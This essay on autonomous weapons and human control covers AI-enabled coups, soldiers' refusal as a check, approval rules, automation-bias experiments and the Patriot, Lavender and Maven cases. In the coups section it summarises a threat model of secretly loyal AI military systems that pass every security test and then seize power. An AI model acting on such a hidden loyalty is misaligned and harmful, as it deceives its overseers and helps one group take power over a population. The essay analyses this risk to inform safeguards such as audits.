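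Russell expects people to find these weapons more useful than nuclear ones because they leave no radioactive wasteland and their users could choose victims by ethnicity, sex or age. He compares the situation to the 1960s, when biologists warned President Lyndon Johnson that American research on biological weapons would produce cheap weapons of mass destruction, which others would probably use against the United States.

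Suppose a commander wants to kill the men of a rebellious town and approves a single attack by 5,000 munitions. The commander knows what they will do, takes a positive step to launch them, and may even boast about it. There is no responsibility gap, since everyone knows whom to blame. A rule that requires only that a human decide permits this massacre, although other laws forbid it.

### Armies need people who might refuse

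Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need, even in established democracies. They describe three ways this could happen:

- *Singular loyalty*: a head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader, and so no longer needs human support for a coup.
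- *Secret loyalty*: the leaders of an AI project build systems that secretly serve them. Military robots might pass every security test and then seize power once an army has deployed them.
- *Exclusive access*: a few officials keep the most capable AI for themselves, and use it to plan, persuade, hack and develop weapons until they are strong enough to take over.

Requiring a human decision does not protect against singular loyalty, in which weapons obey one leader, because that leader would willingly make every decision. It also fails against a secretly loyal system, which would bypass the decision point when it acted on that loyalty.

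Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has raised a similar concern. He warned that soldiers can question or refuse unlawful commands, whereas one leader could in theory control 10 million drones (Business Today, *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army*, 2026). The Decoder reports that his main worry about these weapons is too few "fingers on the button", and that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. On WBUR (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for refusing to let the US military use Anthropic's AI without restrictions. Current systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and there was no adequate oversight for an army of drones with no soldiers deciding whom to shoot. Better software would remove the first problem but could make the second worse, since a reliable drone army is more useful to someone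 trying to seize power.

#### When soldiers have refused

In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President Charles de Gaulle went on the radio and forbade soldiers to obey them. Many conscripts heard the broadcast and refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991, hardliners who had detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to lead the assault, and the coup failed on its third day.

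An officer's refusal does not always prevent an attack. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him, his army went in under other officers, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

A case from Israel shows how much can depend on individual officers. On 29 October 1956, a border police commander ordered his men to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew on Arab villages, including workers returning from the fields who had not heard about it. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon killed nearly 50 people. Officers at several nearby villages received the same order but let most of the returning workers go home. An Israeli court later ruled that soldiers must disobey an order so plainly unlawful that a "black flag" flies over it. Autonomous weapons with one set of instructions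 would probably have acted the same way at every village.

These cases don't show how often soldiers refuse, since people remember the dramatic ones. Noel Sharkey (2012), a roboticist, cites the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Other scholars have sharply criticised Marshall's methods, but studies of earlier battles support the view that many soldiers are reluctant to kill.

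The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) shares Arkin's view that machines could follow the law better than soldiers do. He objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and feels no rage. This is a strong objection to trusting soldiers' judgement in a firefight, but a weaker answer to the worry about coups, because whoever defines a machine's targets still controls it, even if it identifies those targets perfectly.

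#### Refusing a lawful killing

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, value a soldier's refusal to kill even when the order is lawful. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. Like Orwell, a soldier can therefore spare someone out of pity, on principle, or for no reason anyone can explain. Autonomous weapons would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized". Even a weapon programmed to spare more people than the law requires would not allow a last-minute change of heart.

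To isolate this point, Shany and Shereshevsky assume that machines follow the law at least as well as people. They accept that a machine's better record could sometimes outweigh the loss of choice. Their argument therefore puts a heavy burden on governments that want such weapons, but it does not amount to an absolute ban.

### Could several decision points restore the check?

If the problem is that too few people have to agree to an attack, an army could divide the power to approve it among several people, each with a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders. How well this works depends on whether one refusal stops the whole attack or only part of it.

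Suppose 20 people each have a 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order, and decide independently. If each controls a twentieth of the weapons, on average two refuse and 90% of the attack goes ahead. If all 20 must agree before any weapon is used, the attack has only about a 12% chance of going ahead (0.9<sup>20</sup>).

But if each person also has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order, requiring unanimity blocks about a third of lawful operations. An army might reasonably accept this for very large attacks and let one person approve small ones.

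The 12% figure also depends on the leader being unable to choose the 20 people. If the leader picks loyalists who each have a 1% chance of refusing, the attack goes ahead about 82% of the time. Most rulers could easily find 20 loyalists but would struggle to find 20,000. A few human decision-makers therefore cannot replace a large army as a check on the leader unless they owe their jobs to different institutions, such as separate commands or an independent legal service.

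American nuclear missile crews show why extra people are not enough. Two officers must turn their keys together, so neither can launch alone. But their task is to confirm that the order is authentic, not to judge whether it is justified. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for this duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

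Someone with a duty to refuse must be able to see what is happening. The police at Kafr Qasim could see that they were shooting farm workers. If a hundred operators each approve one strike on "an armed man", every request may look plausible, and only the leader knows that the victims all come from one ethnic group. The operators would need information about the whole operation from sources the leader cannot edit, and legal protection if they say no.

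#### Weapons that refuse

Another proposal is to build weapons that refuse unlawful orders, as Arkin's ethical governor was designed to do. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that they would be less objectionable if they could. Arthur Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, accepts that a refusing weapon might prevent crimes but denies that this is human compliance with the law. If the machine blocks a commander's unlawful order, the commander has not chosen to obey the law, and the more the machine enforces the law, the less choice the commander has.

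That matters if the aim is to preserve moral agency, but it would make little difference to the people the machine had refused to kill. The more practical difficulty is who controls the list of things the weapon refuses to do. Somebody must be able to correct a weapon that wrongly refuses to defend a city, and whoever can do that can probably also override its refusal to attack one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one group to control all of those systems.

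### Uses that the rules leave out

#### Software that proposes targets

A rule limited to weapons that engage targets without human intervention does not cover decision support software, whose proposals a person must approve. Such software can still greatly increase the number of attacks, because staff who once spent days identifying each target can receive a long list every morning. An army that goes from 10 targets a day to 200, with a person approving each one, may kill far more people without using an autonomous weapon.

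Much of this debate concerns Israel's use of such software in Gaza since October 2023. Many commentators blame the software for part of the high number of civilian deaths. Shany and Shereshevsky say it may have contributed through its speed in identifying targets, its limited accuracy, or the moral distance it creates. Other possible causes they list are anger and vengeance, loose interpretations of the law, and militants' presence among civilians in a dense city. Nobody knows what the same army would have done without the software, so nobody can say how many deaths to attribute to each cause.

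They do not extend their argument to decision support. A soldier who defers to the software usually does so because it seems better at judging whether a target is lawful. That soldier can still decide not to shoot, and soldiers under heavy social pressure remain responsible for their crimes. But a merely formal ability to refuse is a weak safeguard, because even an operator who approves every name on a list without reading it has that ability. How carefully operators check the software's proposals is an empirical question.

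States may take up the wider question elsewhere. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, report that recent UN discussions add a new forum on military uses of AI, but that forum would still leave out most police work.

#### Policing

The CCW does not cover riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A government could therefore obey every rule on autonomous weapons adopted under the treaty and still send armed drones against demonstrators. This gap matters to anyone worried about coups, because a ruler who uses such weapons against the population may well call it policing.

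Human rights law does apply, and Shany and Shereshevsky note that it becomes more relevant further from the battlefield. It is also stricter than the law of war. Under UN principles from 1990, police may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. An army can lawfully attack a whole class of objects, such as enemy tanks, but police may not kill any class of people on sight. Bounded delegation by target type therefore has no lawful equivalent in lethal policing. But the UN's Human Rights Committee has said only that weapons without human compassion and judgement raise "difficult legal and ethical questions", and has not ruled that human control is compulsory.

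Human control would not settle the main disputes about police robots. In 2016, police in Dallas used a remotely controlled robot to deliver a bomb that killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. People made the decisions in Dallas and would have made them in San Francisco, but residents still argued about when, if ever, police should be able to kill by robot.

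### How supporters of human control reply

Supporters can answer that human control was never meant to replace the law against murder. Approving a massacre is a crime whatever the weapon. A rule requiring human control doesn't change that, just as a rule that surgeons must be sober doesn't allow a sober surgeon to kill a patient. A 2022 opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that people remain responsible for autonomous weapons because they design and deploy them, but it still calls for a ban because the weapons can kill indiscriminately. The supporters' reply is correct, but the law offers little protection against a leader who controls the courts or expects to after a coup.

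They can also point out that the scale argument works only against a weak version of the rule. Article 36 originally called for control over individual attacks, which one approval for 5,000 strikes would not satisfy. If the rule limits the number of attacks per approval, it limits scale as well as who decides. States in the expert group considered such a limit but deleted it from the text.

The effect of a limit is easy to calculate. Let *N* be the number of attacks, *k* the number that one approval may cover, *t* the time each decision takes and *T* the time available. The number of people needed is *Nt*/(*kT*), rounded up. For 10,000 attacks in an hour, with two minutes for each decision:

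| Attacks per approval | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 334 |
| 10 | 34 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

If every attack needs its own approval and each decision takes two minutes, a would-be mass murderer needs 334 accomplices willing to examine and approve the targets. But a malicious group has no reason to take that long, and six people are enough if each approves an attack every two seconds. To limit attacks, the approval rule therefore also needs a minimum time per decision or a limit on how many weapons one operator may control.

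A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would address more of the scale argument, because it would cover the swarms Russell describes. Russell sees no good case for such weapons, but he considers autonomous submarines separately because so few civilians are underwater. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want the same ban for other reasons, which suggests that governments could agree on it without first settling what makes human control meaningful.

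A ban would not stop the software from spreading. *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (Russell, 2022) argues that once someone adapts civilian drone software to kill, its worldwide spread is inevitable. Russell told the Lords that a ban should therefore apply to physical weapons and aim mainly to prevent mass production. An armed group such as Islamic State could convert civilian drones in small numbers, but would gain little from making them autonomous, because human pilots were still more effective at that scale. It could hardly have run a factory making millions of weapons unnoticed.

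Since factories could also make piloted drones and convert them later, Russell suggested two further rules. The number of piloted weapons should roughly match the number of piloting stations, and the weapons should be designed so that a software update can't make them autonomous. These measures are most convincing against armed groups, because a large state could hide a factory more easily, or leave the treaty.

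### Careless and malicious users

The following table compares the main designs and rules, assuming that the user cannot alter the system.

| Design or rule | Careless user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| One approval for unlimited attacks | Little help: one misjudgement affects every strike | No help |
| Veto window | Some help, if a supervisor notices the mistake in time | No help: the user lets the countdown finish |
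| Hand-off on a trigger | Helps when the trigger detects the problem | No help: the decision goes to the same person |
| Limits that the user sets | Help by containing a mistake | No help: the user sets wide limits |
| Approval of each attack | Helps if the person has time and information | Slows a small group, but not a state with many willing operators |
| Fixed cap on attacks per approval | Helps by containing a mistake | Helps if there is also a minimum time per decision |
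| Several approvers from separate institutions | Helps: one may notice another's mistake | Helps if the user cannot appoint them all |
| Ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people | Removes the weapon | Makes large numbers harder to obtain |

The designs in the upper half of the table are still worth having for an army that sincerely tries to follow the law, because carelessness is a greater danger there than malice. But they do little to prevent a massacre or a coup.

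The assumption that the user cannot alter the system is reasonable for a junior officer, and perhaps for a small armed group that buys its weapons. It fails for a head of state who can order the manufacturer to remove the cap. Such a leader would need to persuade only one engineer to change the software, rather than 334 operators to take part in a massacre. To guard against this, an army could require several people from separate institutions to approve any software change and any large attack.

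## Whether the person at the decision point really decides

Most operators want to approve lawful attacks and refuse unlawful ones. Every hand-off design assumes that these operators will use their power to refuse when the machine is wrong.

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 attacks and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. Reviewers approve all 900 correct ones and reject 25 of the wrong ones. The other 75 wrongful attacks go ahead, each with a human approval on record. The review raises the share of correct attacks from 90% to about 92%.

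Reviewers could catch a quarter of a system's errors without using any judgement. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 attacks and 100 of them are wrong. Someone who refused one recommendation in four at random would stop, on average, 25 wrongful attacks and 225 correct ones, and 10% of the attacks that went ahead would still be wrong. A reviewer improves on the system's accuracy only by refusing a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones.

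People can fail at this through *automation bias*, by accepting a machine's advice when they should reject it, or through *algorithm aversion*, by rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. Automation bias also includes missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. Most of the experiments below test only how people respond to advice they receive.

### Experiments with volunteers

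In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to identify it from memory as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

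Participants' first answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In an online version with 423 people, participants changed their answer in 67% of cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Yet the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

These numbers are alarming, but the participants had no way to check the robot's answer. They were unsure of their memory, and in the online version they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Following a second opinion is reasonable in that position. Nobody got advice from a human partner, so the experiment cannot show that people defer to machines in particular. It is a good model of the situation of an operator who sees only a blurred image and a label.

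In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

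Participants changed their answers in 23% of cases. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a modest background, and 16% for those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice than no knowledge. But some of the changes corrected a mistake, so these rates measure how readily people changed their answers after advice, not how often the advice misled them.

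### Soldiers and doctors

Later, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. It estimates that cadets would switch to wrong AI advice 8% of the time, against 18% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but it makes a reviewer's caution depend on what the army says about its own software.

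Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because they counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. Their 516 cadet trials match the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, and about half of that advice was correct, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes many rounds in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

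In the largest military experiment, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, and that more detailed information closed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

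Shereshevsky's study is the best evidence against the claim that soldiers simply obey the machine. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in an officer, and people can trust a machine less than an officer and still approve most of its errors. Shereshevsky also warns that it is a single study with clear limitations.

Seeing the target directly seems to matter a great deal. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those image-recognition software produces, such as a box around an object and its name. The cadets made much the same decisions whether the labels were correct, wrong or absent.

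The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may partly explain why the cadets ignored them. Ignoring the labels also meant losing the benefit of accurate ones. In one set of films, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and an accurate label did not measurably help them.

The clearest test of experienced professionals comes from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

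Wrong advice generally did less harm in these experiments when people could easily check it. Wrong labels barely affected cadets who could see a stranger's hands, and wrong advice rarely swayed cadets who could compare an aircraft with a guide. It did far more harm to people relying on a half-second memory and to radiologists, who had to interpret faint patterns. The radiologists' accuracy fell furthest even though they could study the image, perhaps because ten correct suggestions had first won their trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to verify. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also differ in training, warnings and stakes.

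People also defer to human advisers. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or human adviser, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The experiment had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice simply because someone asked them again. Still, replacing the software with a human analyst would not by itself make the person deciding more independent.

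#### Advice from language models

A language model can give a fluent reason for each recommendation, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that this makes advice more credible to people who cannot test it. The evidence from medicine is mixed. In one randomised trial, cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, doctors' diagnoses showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong.

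*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted. That comparison would reveal wholesale copying, but not whether a doctor would reject a particular wrong suggestion. Neither trial involved targeting, where an operator may have less time and no patient to question.

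#### How far volunteers stand in for crews

Trained crews might be expected to do better than volunteers at a screen because they know their equipment, can call other units, and are accountable for the result. But crews also get tired and frightened, and they use the same system for months. An operator who has just seen 200 correct recommendations has far less reason to stay alert than a volunteer who sees a wrong one every second round. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people made significantly more automation errors when the machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

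The percentages from these experiments therefore cannot serve as estimates for a real targeting cell. But the experiments do show that people can accept wrong advice even when they have the authority to refuse it, an explicit warning and years of professional experience.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery's system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment did not answer the battery's signal. The battery's crew believed the missile was coming for them and fired, killing both men on board the aircraft. On 2 April, another Patriot destroyed a US Navy Hornet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

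Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that routinely favoured the automatic settings. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew who shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. Their battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so they did not have information about the wider air traffic around them.

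Everything the crew could see agreed with the computer, and their training had not taught them to look for this kind of mistake, so too much trust in the computer does not fully explain what they did. Human permission to fire added little protection because the people giving it had almost no information of their own.

In the *Vincennes* disaster, by contrast, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and fired, according to Kahn and colleagues. A policy of distrusting machines would not have saved the passengers.

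### Lavender

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Common Dreams. The officers, who were all anonymous, said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war and that it marked as many as 37,000 people, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*.

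In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one officer said people were often only a "rubber stamp". The officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the article, the army knew that the system made errors in roughly 10% of cases.

The Israeli army replied that the computer's output was only advisory and that people made the key targeting decisions, according to a summary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. However, it told The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. The main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

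| Claim | Basis | Reply or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The army had a system called Lavender that its intelligence staff used | Unnamed officers; the army did not deny that it existed | The army disputes what it did |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Unnamed officers | Being marked did not mean being attacked |
| Reviews took about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer, describing their own practice | Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong |
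| About 10% of cases were errors | Unnamed officers | No public test confirms or refutes it |
| The army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-ranking militant | Soldiers' testimony to the group Breaking the Silence, as the NZ Herald reports | The army says that its assessments follow the law |

If the 20-second account is accurate, more time alone would not have fixed the check. Confirming that a target is male can show that the software has confused a man with his wife, but not that it has wrongly linked a civilian man to Hamas. To find that error, the reviewers would have had to examine the underlying intelligence, which the sources say the army did not require.

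Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in The Washington Post, think that Lavender's use reflected how much certainty commanders required. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British officer with Israeli military connections said that Israeli target officers were content with an 80% probability. This testimony is second-hand, but it shows how an army can decide how much certainty is enough before any reviewer sees a case. If the software's confidence is calibrated, one in five targets scored at 80% is a mistake. An officer who approves them all is following a policy, and whoever set the threshold made the real decision.

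### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively, which combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a Bloomberg report from March, write that the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and was a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

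The command has publicly acknowledged using AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying on 11 March that people will always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when, and that AI tools can shorten some processes to seconds.

Cooper's assurance could be true whether commanders catch nearly every error or none. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many recommendations commanders refused, how many later proved wrong, and what commanders saw besides the recommendation. The number of targets struck shows only that the process was fast. Outsiders therefore know that AI supported American targeting on a large scale, but not how much the human decision changed.

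### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human operator is blamed despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Unlike a responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame, a moral crumple zone leaves someone to blame who may be the wrong person.

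In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but repeatedly misclassified her, and Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's idea does not require the operator to be innocent. This driver was careless, but Uber had given the driver a monotonous task that people do badly and then relied on the driver as the last safeguard.

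The approvals for the 75 wrongful attacks could work in the same way. Each record lists an operator and a time, so an investigator can easily conclude that the operator made the mistake. A fairer investigator would ask how many of the 100 errors other careful reviewers would have caught with the same screen, information and time. If they would have caught 90, the operator was probably negligent. If they would also have caught about 25, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the review or decided it was good enough.

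Australia's targeting doctrine does not set a standard for judging a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. Until it does, requiring human approval may make it easier to attribute attacks to a person without making the attacks more careful.

### What improves review

#### More time

Giving reviewers more time is a weak remedy on its own. Research across aviation, medicine and the military suggests that people skip independent checks most when they are under mental strain, so easing the time pressure should help. But Holbrook and colleagues let participants look at the target image for as long as they liked, and most still deferred. More time helps reviewers who can use it for an independent check, such as calling a patrol or studying a second camera, so the useful minimum is the time that check takes.

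#### Independent information

The films of armed and unarmed strangers suggest that seeing the target directly protects people from being misled by wrong labels. Information is most useful when it comes from a source other than the system that made the recommendation. If software mistakes a water tanker for a radar truck, a person looking at an enlarged version of the same image may make the same mistake, but a scout or a different sensor may reveal it.

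Explanations work less well. In the Israeli experiments, giving people more information made them as willing to accept the machine's recommendations as those of a human officer, which helps only when the recommendations are right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

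Holbrook and colleagues recommend designs that make people think before they see the machine's answer, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance. But their own participants reversed their answers even though they had committed to them before the robot spoke. An early judgement might still be useful as a record. If an operator changed "civilian" to "enemy" after seeing the machine's advice, a system could hold the attack and refer it to someone else.

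#### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch a quarter of the errors independently, and either can stop an attack, together they catch about 44% (1 − 0.75<sup>2</sup>). Of the 100 wrongful recommendations, 56 would get through, compared with 75 under a single reviewer. The second reviewer also adds mistaken refusals. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, the number refused rises from 45 to about 88.

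Two reviewers who share a screen are rarely independent. In a study of simulated flights published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that having a second crew member did not reduce automation errors. Each reviewer may also relax because the other is there. Lushenko (2026) found in *AI, trust, and the war room* that senior US officers trusted AI more when people kept some control over it. A second reviewer is likely to add most when that person has different information, cannot see the first reviewer's decision, and works for a different commander.

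#### Training

The West Point results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. The cadets also knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds. In a simulation of breast-cancer assessments, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among trainee doctors at a more advanced stage of training, but the sample included only 20 trainees.

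Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms where the AI was wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the older research in 2010 and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. Training probably only reduces it.

The content of training may matter more than the hours spent on it. The Patriot crew had plenty of practice at recognising threats but little at recognising false ones. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* recommends simulations that teach commanders to notice when a system is behaving abnormally, along with procedures that encourage them to use the system critically. It says that the Israeli army does this.

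#### Planted test cases

An army could test how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong into their normal work. Airport security already does something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 25 of 100 planted errors, the army can be 95% confident that their true catch rate for errors of that kind is between about 17% and 34%. It should also measure how often they refuse correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who refused at random would look careful.

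Planting errors for reviewers to catch may also keep them alert. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An accurate targeting system also makes few errors, and planting some would make them more common, though the same effect may not occur in a targeting cell. The system must make it impossible for an approved test case to launch a weapon, and a reviewer who suspects a test may refuse a real and urgent request.

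Test scores would also give commanders something to reward besides speed. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and how an institution evaluates its staff determine whether people treat judgement as a duty or a hindrance. An operator who refuses ten recommendations in a shift may be judging them well or badly, but a commander who counts only completed attacks will treat the refusals as a problem either way.

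## Whether speed, jamming and numbers leave time for a person

Calling a patrol, studying a second camera or bringing in another reviewer can improve a decision, but each takes time. Armed forces object that an army that waits for a person will lose to one that does not. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) quotes Robert Work's phrase for what militaries want from AI, "machine speed", which would let them act before an opponent can respond. The objection covers three problems: attacks that come too fast, radio links that fail, and more targets than people can examine.

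### Speed

The objection is strongest for missile defence. A ship's radar usually detects a sea-skimming missile only when it comes over the horizon, perhaps 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in 83 seconds, and at three times that speed in 28. The ship's close-in gun reaches about two kilometres, so it has between two and seven seconds to hit the missile. If the crew had to approve each burst, the gun might not fire in time to save the ship.

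Navies therefore make the decision earlier, when the crew set what counts as a threat and switch on the gun's automatic mode. This combines bounded delegation with a veto window. It works because little else at sea moves like a missile, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had many friendly aircraft overhead.

An army hunting a parked truck has no such deadline, so it cannot justify automatic fire by pointing to the ship's gun.

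Attack drones give defenders more time to respond than missiles do, but faster drones are reducing that time. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that Russia began sending more jet-powered drones as Ukraine was getting better at stopping its propeller-driven Shaheds. On 28 August Russia attacked with 96 strike drones, 70% of them jet-powered (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). A propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres, while a jet drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour takes less than four. That is still long enough for a person to authorise the defence, though perhaps not to examine every drone.

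Ukraine is developing interceptor drones that can find and chase attackers by themselves. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a deputy defence minister says no such system exists yet, but some devices have part of the capability. A developer thought there could be thousands by the end of 2026. Their targets carry no crew, and Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so this use is closer to the ship's gun than to a search for vehicles.

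### Jamming

Software now lets many drones in Ukraine finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Trench Art dates the first large-scale use of this software to 2025, on short-range drones, and its spread to medium-range ones to 2026.

Nobody has published the share of all attacks that end this way. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones carried out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But that figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

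The most specific figure for AI guidance is for the Hornet, an American-made weapon that can fly more than 200 kilometres. A defence source said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 of them against targets in Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output of small piloted drones in 2025 at 4.5 million, or about 1.1 million every three months, and the number of Hornets is less than 1% of the three-month figure. Some of the small drones also have AI guidance, but it is unclear how many.

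#### What a lost link requires

Suppose a pilot marks a truck when the drone is 500 metres away, and the link then fails. At 30 metres per second, the drone hits the truck about 17 seconds later. If civilians again have a 2% chance of arriving in any ten minutes, the chance that they arrive in those 17 seconds is about 0.06%. For a munition that loses its link at launch and searches for two hours, the chance is about 22%. Jamming is therefore a good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has chosen, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target.

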